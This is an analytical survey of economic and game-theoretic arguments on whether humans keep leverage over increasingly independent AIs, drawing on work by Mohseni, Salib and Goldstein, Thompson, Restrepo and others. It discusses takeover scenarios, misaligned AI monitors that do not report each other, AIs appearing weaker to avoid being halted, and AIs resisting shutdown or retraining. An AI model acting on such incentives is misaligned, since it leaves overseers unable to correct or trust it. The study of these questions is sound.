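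To let humans have a share of 0.25, a fully independent AI gives up 0.25κ of its output and provides a human payoff of 0.63. It prefers this to keeping everything only if 0.63α is at least 0.25κ(1 − α). Rearranged, the requirement is

α ≥ 0.25κ/(0.25κ + 0.63).

No bargaining rule can lower this minimum. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the condition is stricter, because the AI stops giving as soon as the next unit of resources is worth more to it than the good that unit would do humans. The condition becomes α > κ/(κ + 1.47), where 1.47 is the rate at which the human payoff is rising at a share of 0.25.

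| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargaining rule | α required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

At κ = 10, the minimum α is about 0.80, which means that the AI must count a unit of human payoff as worth four units of its own output. At κ = 100, the minimum is about 0.98, and the AI must count a unit of human payoff as worth forty. Mohseni warns that these figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. With any fixed choice of units, though, the minimum still rises towards 1 as κ increases.

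The rise depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to it must grow without limit, relative to that unit's value to humans at their old payoff. This might be true of an AI that wants as many computers as possible, but it would not be true of one that wants to finish a particular proof, since more resources would hardly help it after some point.

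Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, with and without the premise. Where θ, δ and the AI's bargaining power were all high, the median α required was 0.98 when the value of the AI's output grew with capability, and 0.51 when it did not. Without that growth, no combination in that group required near-perfect alignment. These figures reflect the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

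The premise is plausible for open-ended goals, since more resources help with almost any of them, but the model does not show that advanced AIs will have such goals. Mohseni also assumes that θ, δ and the AI's bargaining power rise, and γ falls, as AI becomes more capable. The case for rising independence (θ) is that AI may learn to do all human work and robots may take over the supply chain for computing, but θ might never reach 1 if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

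The outcome also depends on how the AI cares about humans. In the model, it weighs human welfare against its output, so the more it can produce, the more output it gives up by looking after humans. An AI that treated people's old standard of living as a fixed minimum would maintain that minimum at any κ. Mohseni counts constraints inside an AI as a form of alignment, so this does not contradict the conclusion that humans would depend on the AI's values. But near-perfect alignment in the model need not mean near-perfect agreement with humans about everything.

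### Which AIs spread, and which humans keep leverage

Even if most AIs care about humans, the ones that care less may spread faster. Mohseni assumes that each variant multiplies at a rate proportional to what it keeps. Aligned variants give a share to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything but risk a sanction. A sanction can be any loss, such as when a developer retires the variant or customers leave it.

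Suppose aligned variants keep 0.75 of their resources and leave 0.25 to humans, while misaligned variants leave humans nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned variant 40% of the time and take half its resources, it loses 0.20 on average, keeps 0.80 and spreads. If they catch it 60% of the time, it loses 0.30 on average, keeps 0.70 and dies out. Misaligned variants spread whenever the expected sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to humans, so more generous aligned AIs need stricter policing of misaligned ones.

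Using AIs as monitors adds a tipping point, because misaligned AIs do not report each other. Suppose monitors catch 80% of misaligned variants when nearly all AIs are aligned, and the penalty is still half. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below 37.5% of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

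One well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect humans either. If several AIs care about people, each would prefer that another AI give to them, and the AIs that give the most grow the slowest. In a simulation along the path described earlier, 80% of the AI population began with an alignment of 0.99 or more. The average human payoff fell below its old level when θ reached about 0.78 with a fixed mix of variants, and about 0.36 with fast selection.

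The result assumes that variants spread by keeping resources. At present developers decide which models to copy, and they may favour models that treat people well, much as farmers breed docile animals. Mohseni counts this selection as a sanction on the other models. The sanction works only if developers can tell the variants apart, and capable AIs may have reason to make that difficult. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by appearing weaker, provided that it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. An aligned AI that values continuing has this incentive too. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone and suggests tracking how much of the labour, chips and power used by AI still requires humans.

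An AI's dependence on humans may not protect any particular group of them. Suppose two countries can each supply the chips that an AI needs, and each would get a payoff of 0.3 if the AI bought from the other. If the first asks for 0.6, the second can ask for 0.5 and win the contract. They undercut each other until the winner gets 0.3, no matter how badly the AI needs chips. Suppliers keep leverage only at a chokepoint, where the AI cannot get the same thing from anyone else, for example because the suppliers act as one.

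People who control a chokepoint need not share its benefits. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the AI's computing and does not need its care until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 by the time θ reaches 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If both parameters were set to the elite's values, the majority would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Still, the example is a reason to ask who would benefit from plans to govern AI by controlling chips. States that rely little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, and an elite funded by AI might be less accountable too.

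### Whether an independent AI would leave humans alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues instead that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. An AI may want to weaken the people who run governments and armies, because they can block its plans, but it has little reason to fight people without that power. Hunter-gatherers today, for example, obstruct almost nobody's ambitions, though they would if they controlled the major powers.

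Mohseni accepts the argument in the case of an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything humans have. In that case δ is 0, and humans keep their old payoff even if the AI has nothing to do with them. Mutualism would still end, but people would be no worse off than before AI. Barnett's objection therefore challenges only the claim that humans would be harmed.

AIs could harm people without being hostile to them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of humans with orangutans, whose forests people destroy for the land even though most people would prefer orangutans to thrive. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about people at all, people tend to die as a side effect. Hunter-gatherers have also lost land to people who did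 not consider them a threat. Barnett's argument is therefore convincing about deliberate attacks, but people would be safe only if AIs also did not want the land and other resources they live on.

It also applies best after the transition. While an AI is becoming independent, it may already be strong enough to win a conflict and humans may still be strong enough to obstruct it, which gives it both the means and a motive to fight. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise places the main risk of extinction during the transition. It forecasts that afterwards, AIs that endorse human welfare even slightly will leave people comfortable on modest resources, but permanently without power.

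That forecast relies on humans needing few resources. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with access to the solar system could spare the planet and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that the AI would still need a reason to do so. Keeping forty-one stones at home would take almost no effort, but hardly anyone does it. They add that the AI will start out on Earth, so it may want the planet's resources before it can easily reach any others.

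Mohseni's model supports both sides of this exchange. At θ = 1 and γ = 0, an AI that does not care at all gives humans nothing, however rich the economy is. But if the AI cares somewhat, the share of resources that humans need matters a great deal. Suppose κ rises from 10 to 100 and AI also makes human resources ten times more productive, so that s rises from 4 to 40. The share that humans need falls from 0.25 to 0.025, and the minimum α stays at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.98. The required alignment keeps rising only if the AI's uses for resources grow faster than human needs shrink. Human needs cannot shrink forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy, but an AI with an open-ended goal can keep finding uses for more resources.

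Much then depends on whether advanced AIs will care about humans a little or not at all. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* agrees that if AIs had effectively all the power and no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But it considers slight care quite possible, and guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they consider the hope that an AI would spend a billionth of the universe's resources on free people getting what they want, and conclude that it is probably an illusion. They compare such care with humanity's apparent preference for preserving the environment, which they do not expect would actually preserve it. Neither position is based on measurements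 of how much future AIs will care.

Food and housing might also not be enough for people who want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni considers an AI with a bounded goal and all the bargaining power, and humans for whom no gain in consumption would make up for losing all control. Suppose the humans value control and consumption equally, and the AI expects to achieve 80% of its goal if left alone. The AI then needs an α of at least 0.44 to accept oversight that would correct it half the time, and at least 0.62 if correction is certain. Better oversight requires more alignment because the AI has more to lose by accepting it. This requirement applies even if insatiable goals are rare, but it does not grow with capability.

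### Mitochondria, livestock and horses

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Farm animals and their owners have depended on each other for thousands of years. If the stronger partner has kept the weaker one in these cases, an AI might keep humans.

Mohseni replies that such partnerships last for one of two reasons. The first is that the stronger partner still needs the weaker one's work. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired a chemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. The second is that the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, and farmers decide which animals breed. Humans might survive in this second way, but they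 would be the domesticated partner, on terms set by the AI, which few people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI have in mind.

Horses show what can happen to a domesticated partner that loses its economic use. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, the horse population fell by more than 80% after its peak around 1910, as motor vehicles took over its work. Horses remain because some are still useful and because people like them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that better machines would have reduced the number further, especially if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that advanced AI would not make human labour worthless, and reports that among the most common replies was that horses too must have had a comparative advantage in something.

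The fall in horse numbers is good evidence that past usefulness does not protect a partner without leverage. It is weaker evidence about humans, who start out owning the data centres and writing the laws, and who can see the change coming. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They would expect the humans there to end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could predict when or under what form of government. But people, unlike mice, can plan for that outcome. Mohseni argues that human leverage gives people time to develop ways to verify alignment, make AI goals satiable and bind AIs to future terms while humans can still halt development.

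## The view that trade and law will keep humans and AIs useful to each other

A worker can be worth hiring even if a machine is better at every task. Economists have used this idea for two centuries to explain why highly productive countries trade with less productive ones, and some expect it to hold for AI too. If they are right, humans and AIs could keep gaining from cooperation long after AIs surpass people at every task. Some legal scholars add that both sides will need courts to enforce their bargains, or they may fight before they can trade.

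### Trading with a partner that is better at everything

Suppose an AI has 100 hours of computing time a week, and in each hour it can either produce 20 chip designs or use robots to make 4 server repairs. A human workforce has 100 hours of labour a week, and in each hour it can produce 1 design or make 2 repairs. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 5 designs for every repair it makes, while the humans give up only half a design. The humans therefore have a comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides gain if the AI gives them between half a design and 5 designs for each repair.

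Suppose the AI needs 80 repairs a week and the humans need 120. If they trade, the humans spend all their time on repairs and sell 80 of them to the AI for 1 design each.

| | Working alone | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 1,600 designs, 80 repairs | 1,920 designs, 80 repairs |
| **Humans** | 40 designs, 120 repairs | 80 designs, 120 repairs |

An AI a hundred times faster at both jobs would still gain from trade, because it would still give up 5 designs for each repair it made. But people can make only 200 repairs a week, which would take the original AI 50 hours. That is half the capacity of an AI with 100 hours of computing time, but only 0.5% of the capacity of one with 10,000 hours.

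The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this reasoning to a world in which AI is better than people at every job. Suppose a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value when an AI doctor uses it for an appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so it makes more sense for the human doctor to see the patient.

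Many technologists replied that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that cheaper computing makes society richer, which raises demand for whatever AI does best. As long as computing power is limited, using it for a minor task means giving up something more valuable. Smith concluded that well-paid work for nearly everyone was possible and perhaps likely, but not guaranteed.

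Smith's exception is important because AIs and people both need energy and land, although computing power limits only AIs. If AI owners can turn more energy into more AI, they may bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel or food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and that land and time became more valuable in other uses. Smith also mentions famine in India in the late 1800s, which killed millions and is thought to have been made worse by growing cash crops.

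Smith doubted that energy would become the main limit on AI. He pointed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices had not risen in the same way, so he reasoned that something else must make computing power expensive to build. But Rock's Law is about the cost of making chips, and chips also use energy for as long as they run. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he described the economic danger of AI as the loss of land and energy to data centres, and called for laws to limit how much of each they can use.

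### Why trade might need law

Comparative advantage explains why both sides would gain from trade, but not why the stronger side would pay for what it could take. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes this problem worse because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company has reason to shut down or retrain an AI that only partly shares its goals, since a more obedient replacement would be worth more. The AI cannot pursue its own goals after a shutdown, so it has reason to resist, and it can expect the police and the army to side with the company.

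Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game played once, in which each side can attack (disable the other permanently) or ignore (leave the other alone). They have in mind AIs of roughly human ability, which could win or lose a fight.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

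Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. A successful attacker gets the loser's resources, being attacked without fighting back is worse than fighting back, and war between the two sides destroys the most. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects a shutdown. A legal right not to be shut down might help, but only with certain payoffs. In the game above, humans who control the AI could give it 1,500 and keep 3,500. The AI would then get more by obeying than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans would get more than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides, because giving the AI at least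 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gives the AI comes out of their share.

The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, either, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue and perhaps no court. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should instead be able to make ordinary contracts, such as one to trade a vaccine design for computing time. They give each sale the same payoffs as the trades between the two AI agents described earlier, so without a court each side would do best by cheating. With an enforceable contract, each side gets 3 if both keep it. If one side breaks it, the court makes that side pay damages, and each side gets 2 after legal costs, so neither has a reason to cheat.

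The AI would need two other rights for its contracts to be worth anything. If it had no property rights, its owner or a government could confiscate whatever it earned. If it had no right under tort law to sue for deliberate harm, anyone could force it to accept bad terms by threatening to destroy it.

With these rights, an attack still gains the attacker 5,000, but it ends all trade. If each sale is worth 3, 1,667 sales are worth 5,001, so two parties that expect to trade at least that often do better to keep the peace. Each sale is small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of further sales discourages an attack, which no court could punish.

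Salib and Goldstein leave the weight of the future (β) out of this calculation and suggest that including it would only raise the number of sales required, but it could also make peace impossible. An endless series of sales is worth 3/(1 − β), which exceeds 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994. If β is 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, and no number of sales is enough. However, β here applies from one sale to the next, so its annual equivalent can be lower. For parties that trade once a day, the annual figure must be above about 0.80, and more frequent trade would lower that threshold further.

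A decline in the gains from trade is more serious. If the AI's gain from each sale falls from 3 to 1 while its gain from a successful attack stays at 5,000, β must be above 0.9998 for peace to last. An AI could therefore attack while trade is still profitable, as the theory of repeated games predicts when the gains from cooperation shrink and the gain from attacking does not. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that peace requires trade to have no fixed number of rounds. If both sides knew when the AI would stop needing people, each would have reason to attack before the other did.

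Even with a high β, the new game is a stag hunt, so each side needs to believe that the other will keep the peace. Either peace or war is stable if both sides expect it. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help here too, by showing publicly that humans intend to trade.

War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to compromise. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. But a weak party can expect much less from a compromise. If the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2% of resources, the AI expects about 93% from fighting and humans about 5%. Peace is still better for both, but humans might get only 5% to 7% of the total.

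The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from relations between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. These findings support the general idea, but people on both sides of those conflicts needed food, safety and income for their whole lives, so the findings are weak evidence of how a partner that is steadily outgrowing its need for trade would behave.

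Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would gain nothing from the rights they propose if it could win a war while losing almost nothing and could do everything it wanted without human help. The same is true of an AI that is short of energy, because people use energy to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

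Salib and Goldstein expect most AIs to fall well short of this. An AI that wants to find prime numbers will never run out of them, so it might always prefer to pay people to maintain its servers. A very capable AI that was short of energy might build fusion reactors and then run short of chips instead. To keep AIs from outgrowing the arrangement too quickly, Salib and Goldstein would not give them rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

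### Shared law without shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made a case for law that relies less on human work remaining valuable. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared the arrival of advanced robots to retiring abroad. Retirees don't need neighbours who share their values, but they do need neighbours who obey laws against theft and violence. Hanson argued that when robots become far more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell but could live comfortably on what they own. This would require robots to use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves.

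This argument has an advantage over the argument from trade, because property can support someone who no longer works. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which values an AI should have. But it works only if leaving humans out of the law that protects AIs from each other would be difficult or disadvantageous for the AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would be, comparing human property to a hen's eggs.

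Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on a case that gives some support to both sides. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants whom it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to the people it imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. A legal system that stopped protecting one group thus became less useful to others, as Hanson's argument would suggest. But the seizures continued despite the economic damage. The foreign merchants also had loans at stake, whereas AIs would have less reason to object to the seizure of human property if few of them had lent to humans or traded with them.

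### Why a superintelligence might take only part of what people produce

A superintelligence might be too strong for any court to restrain. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks what a superintelligence would do if it cared nothing for people but wanted something they produced, such as zinc to make paperclips.

If several superintelligences control different territories, people can move some of their production to whichever one takes less. This gives each one a reason to limit its demands. It works only if people can move and the superintelligences do not agree to take everything.

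People with nowhere to go still have some protection if their ruler is patient. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in what his subjects will produce later. Suppose that the superintelligence gets S if it takes everything this year. People then have little reason to work, so it gets only s in each later year. If it taxes them moderately instead, it gets T every year. Taxing is at least as good when

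T/(1 − β) ≥ S + βs/(1 − β), or β ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 5, T = 3 and s = 1, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People don't need to organise any punishment, because their lower output already punishes enough.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against training AIs to care only about the near future, which has been proposed as a way to make them less inclined to seek power. A powerful AI with such preferences might take everything at once.

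In Thompson's model, people have some leverage even over an AI that has only one chance to take from them. They can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI pays them in advance. The AI will pay if β is at least I/E, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and E is what it gets from trade. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, cannot escape to a rival, and face an AI that cares little about the future.

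Thompson also accepts that the AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still give them food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive. People would be worse off than under a government that could enforce their rights, but they would survive.

This assumes that the AI cannot make better use of the resources that people live on. Thompson explains in a footnote that the AI values human output because of comparative advantage, but his model does not let it replace people. Patience protects people from being robbed, but if the AI could replace them, patience could also make it more likely to do so. Suppose the AI could spend 10 once on machines, and then get 4 a year from the same land and energy instead of 3 a year in tax. The extra 1 a year is worth 1/(1 − β), which exceeds 10 if β is above 0.9. An AI with a β of 0.7 would therefore tax people, while a more patient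 one with a β of 0.95 would replace them.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in what people own. It would have little reason to steal, but it might pollute the environment or cause other harm. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. That would work only if they had something it wanted, and a self-sufficient AI may not want anything they can offer.

### What human work would be worth

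The arguments from trade hold only if human work keeps some value for AIs. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calculates that value for an economy in which computing power keeps growing and AI can do every job if given enough of it. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing (such as energy production), from supplementary work, which it doesn't (such as arts and crafts). In this economy, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Some kinds of supplementary work may be done only by people.

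Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not reserve any of the bottleneck work for people as computing power grows. If it did, people in the earlier example would make all the repairs while the AI produced all the designs. But when the AI's computing time grows from 100 hours to 10,000, it needs far more repairs than people can make, so it has to make some itself. An extra repair by a human is then worth 5 designs to the AI, because it could produce that many in the time it takes to make a repair. An hour of human labour produces 2 repairs, so it is worth 10 designs, or half an hour of computing time.

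In a competitive market, wages settle at that level. More generally, Restrepo finds that people who do the same work as AI earn the value of the computing power their work saves. People who do the supplementary work that AI leaves to them earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI, since otherwise employers would automate that work too. Wages therefore stay above zero, however capable AI becomes.

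People would become a tiny part of the economy, however. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that the world's computers perform about 10²¹, and that they might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would perform about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, a negligible share of the total. Nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in such a future no one would notice.

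Workers might still earn more in total than they would have without AI. Restrepo argues that a group of people could always cut themselves off from AI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient market they must earn at least as much by staying. The argument fails if they also need land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks any loss would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that only helps people who own those resources.

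Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic about wages. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can do a growing share. Wages can rise forever if enough human tasks always remain too complex for machines. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do them all, and wages collapse to what it costs to have a machine do the same work. In their simulations of full automation within 5 or 20 years, the economy grows up to ten times faster than usual while wages collapse. A shortage of minerals or other fixed resources makes the outcome worse for workers.

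These results are consistent with Restrepo's. He compares wages with those in a world without computers, while Korinek and Suh track wages as automation proceeds. Shortly before full automation, people who do the tasks that machines cannot yet do are scarce and well paid, and they lose that extra pay once machines can do those tasks too. Restrepo finds the same sudden loss when a lack of suitable algorithms, rather than of computing power, has been holding automation back. Workers can therefore be better off than their ancestors but much worse off than they were a year earlier.

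Society can also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but society would give up a growing share of output. Both choices require people to retain control over the law, so they cannot explain how people keep that control.

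### Whether the gains would pay for food and energy

Although comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, people may still earn too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* notes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while earning a fraction of their current wages.

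The example of designs and repairs can also include the cost of living. The 100 hours that people work each week save the AI 50 hours of computing time. Suppose that the food, heating and land they need could otherwise support 80 hours of computing. If they own nothing, they can earn at most the equivalent of 50 hours but need 80, so they cannot survive on their wages. Yet every repair they sell benefits them and may benefit the AI.

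If people also own land and energy worth 40 hours of computing, their income can reach 90 hours, which is enough to live on. But if the AI took everything they used, it would gain resources worth 80 hours and lose work worth 50. That net gain of 30 hours a week would give it a reason to break the law despite the gains from trade. A higher wage would help people support themselves, but it would also leave the AI with less to lose by ending the trade.

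Trade alone can keep both sides at peace only if human work is worth more to the AI than the resources people need to live. Mohseni gives a similar condition, that the AI will give up no more for human help than that help is worth. If human work is worth less than those resources, people depend on property rights, limits on data centres or a share of the income from computing. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute that income or treat computing power as a public resource. Such measures could work well while AI companies still answer to governments and governments to people, but they would offer less protection against an AI that could ignore both.

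The comparison also depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need computer chips to survive, so if chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the resources that keep people alive might support only 20 hours of computing instead of 80. Human work worth 50 hours of computing would then easily justify using those resources to support people. Smith, Salib and Goldstein all rely on some version of this case. It could last a long time if chips remain difficult to make, but the theory of comparative advantage doesn't ensure that they will.

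### Whether AI's dependence on people is ending

Most people on both sides of this debate could accept that trade protects people only while AIs need them. They disagree about whether and when AIs will stop needing people.

AIs need people least for work done on computers, where Salib and Goldstein think AIs already have the advantage. They point to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. One model's skill at hacking suggests that digital work will not keep people useful to AIs for long, though it does not show that AIs could do research or management without people.

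AIs depend on people much more for physical production. People mine the materials and build and maintain the chip factories, power stations and electricity grids. The lithography machines that print circuits onto the most advanced chips all come from one Dutch company, ASML. The rising cost of chip factories, which Smith described, suggests how much specialised equipment and skill an AI would have to replace to make its own hardware.

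Robotics is the least certain factor here. Salib and Goldstein write that people are still far better than AIs at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry. Their evidence includes a slow laundry-folding robot from 2022 and a scripted Tesla demonstration from January 2024, so it probably understates what robots can do at the end of 2026. They do not expect the human advantage in physical work to last very long, and it could end even sooner if some AI-led research goes into better robots.

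An AI's independence (θ) need not rise in proportion to its share of the work. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks complement each other, so doing more of one cannot make up for the absence of another. For example, a data centre with excellent software and no electricity produces nothing. On this assumption, an AI that could do 99% of the necessary tasks might still be unable to sustain much without people. This supports the view that trade will last, because the people who do the remaining 1% would have a great deal of leverage if they acted together.

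It also means the leverage could disappear suddenly when AIs learn the last of those tasks. An AI with a stock of chips and spare parts might be able to do without people even sooner, since it could run existing machines while it learned to make new ones. People might get little warning from their wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, if investment keeps up with automation, wages can stay high until the last tasks are close to being automated, so people could be earning more than ever shortly before AIs stopped needing them.

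## The view that a balance of power can hold a coalition together

Trade and law can hold partners together while each has something the other wants. But allies who have beaten their only rival may want nothing more from each other, and the strongest could try to take everything. In *Brothers in arms*, an experiment with people, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) found that former allies fought each other harder over the spoils than strangers did. The allies expected this and put less effort into beating the enemy. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that victors were more likely to fight if a peaceful split would be unequal, and that unenforceable promises not to attack did not make peace more likely.

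Some coalitions nevertheless outlast their enemies. One explanation from coalition theory is that each member leaves the others alone for fear of becoming the next victim. This requires neither goodwill nor further gains.

### Fear of the next expulsion

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this fear in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006; final version published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*). In their model, the members of a group, such as a junta, must divide a fixed prize. Each has some power, which could come from soldiers, votes or money. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who get nothing and never return. The survivors can then expel each other in the same way, until no group wants another expulsion. Those who remain share the prize in proportion to their power.

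In the model, nobody can make a binding promise, so a member who helps expel a rival can't count on favors in return. The prize is the same size no matter who is left, so no member gains from another's presence. The model therefore starts after the gains from cooperation have ended.

A coalition is self-enforcing, or stable, if every group strong enough to expel the rest would be unstable afterwards. Checking this means starting with the smallest groups and working up, much as backward induction starts with the last round. A single member is always stable. A pair almost never is, because unless the two are exactly equal in power, the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and can expel the weaker.

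Now suppose there are three members, called 3, 4 and 5 after their powers. The total is 12, so expelling one takes a combined power of more than 6. No member has that much alone, but any two do together. If all three stay, they get 25%, 33% and 42% of the prize.

| Pair | Combined power | Shares if the pair lasted | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 and 4** | 7 | 43% and 57% | Member 4 expels member 3 |
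| **3 and 5** | 8 | 37.5% and 62.5% | Member 5 expels member 3 |
| **4 and 5** | 9 | 44% and 56% | Member 5 expels member 4 |

Both members of any pair would be better off if the pair lasted. But the weaker one knows it would end up with nothing, so it refuses to join, and all three stay. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their key insight as the idea that a coalition is stable because the smaller groups that could take it over are unstable. They suggest that three-person juntas should therefore be more common than two-person ones.

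Greater power does not guarantee a place in the coalition. If a member with power 10 joins members 3, 4 and 5, the original three hold 12 of the total power of 22. They can expel the newcomer and know that they will be stable afterwards, so they do. The newcomer cannot prevent this by offering one or two of them a partnership, because it would hold more than half of the power in any such group and could expel its partners.

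People also avoid partners who are too strong. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) had four players form coalitions to win a prize. One player had more votes than each of the others, but not a majority. When the players agreed on the division as they formed the coalition, the extra votes did not harm the strong player. In another version, they divided the prize only after the coalition had formed. A player with more than twice a weak player's votes could then dictate the division to a single partner, and was significantly less likely to end up in the winning coalition. Letting the players discuss the division beforehand did not solve the problem.

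A very strong member can still be safe from expulsion if the others have reason to fear each other. Suppose five members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The four weaker members together have 22 of the total 42, just enough to expel member 20. But they need the help of member 10, which will refuse because the other three would expel it next. Member 20 could expel some of the others with the help of a single ally, but it would then have more than half of the power in the smaller group, so no one will help it and all five stay.

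This arrangement lasts only while everyone remains. If any of the four weaker members left, the other three would have at most 19 between them, and member 20 would rule alone. If member 20 left, members 3, 4 and 5 would expel member 10.

### Changes that end the balance

Fear of the next expulsion can thus hold a coalition together long after it has achieved its purpose. But the fear depends on how much power each member has, and a single change can remove it. These are some possible changes to the coalition of 3, 4 and 5:

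| Change | New powers | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| **A strong member joins** | 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| **A weak member joins** | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| **Member 3 leaves** | 4, 5 | 5 |
| **Member 5 grows to 8** | 3, 4, 8 | 8 |
| **Every member's power doubles** | 6, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 10 |

The weak newcomer does more damage than the strong one. Before it arrives, members 3 and 4 cannot safely expel member 5, because member 4 would then expel member 3. Once the newcomer, member 2, joins, they can expel member 5 safely, because 2, 3 and 4 form a stable group with 9 of the 14 units of power. Member 3's share of the prize rises from 25% to 33%, and member 4's from 33% to 44%.

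A known end date is dangerous too, as it is in repeated games. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, expulsions continue until nobody wants another. If there were time for only one more, members 3 and 4 could expel member 5 and keep the whole prize, because member 4 would have no time to turn on member 3. Member 5 could foresee this but couldn't find an ally to act first, because it would expel that ally next.

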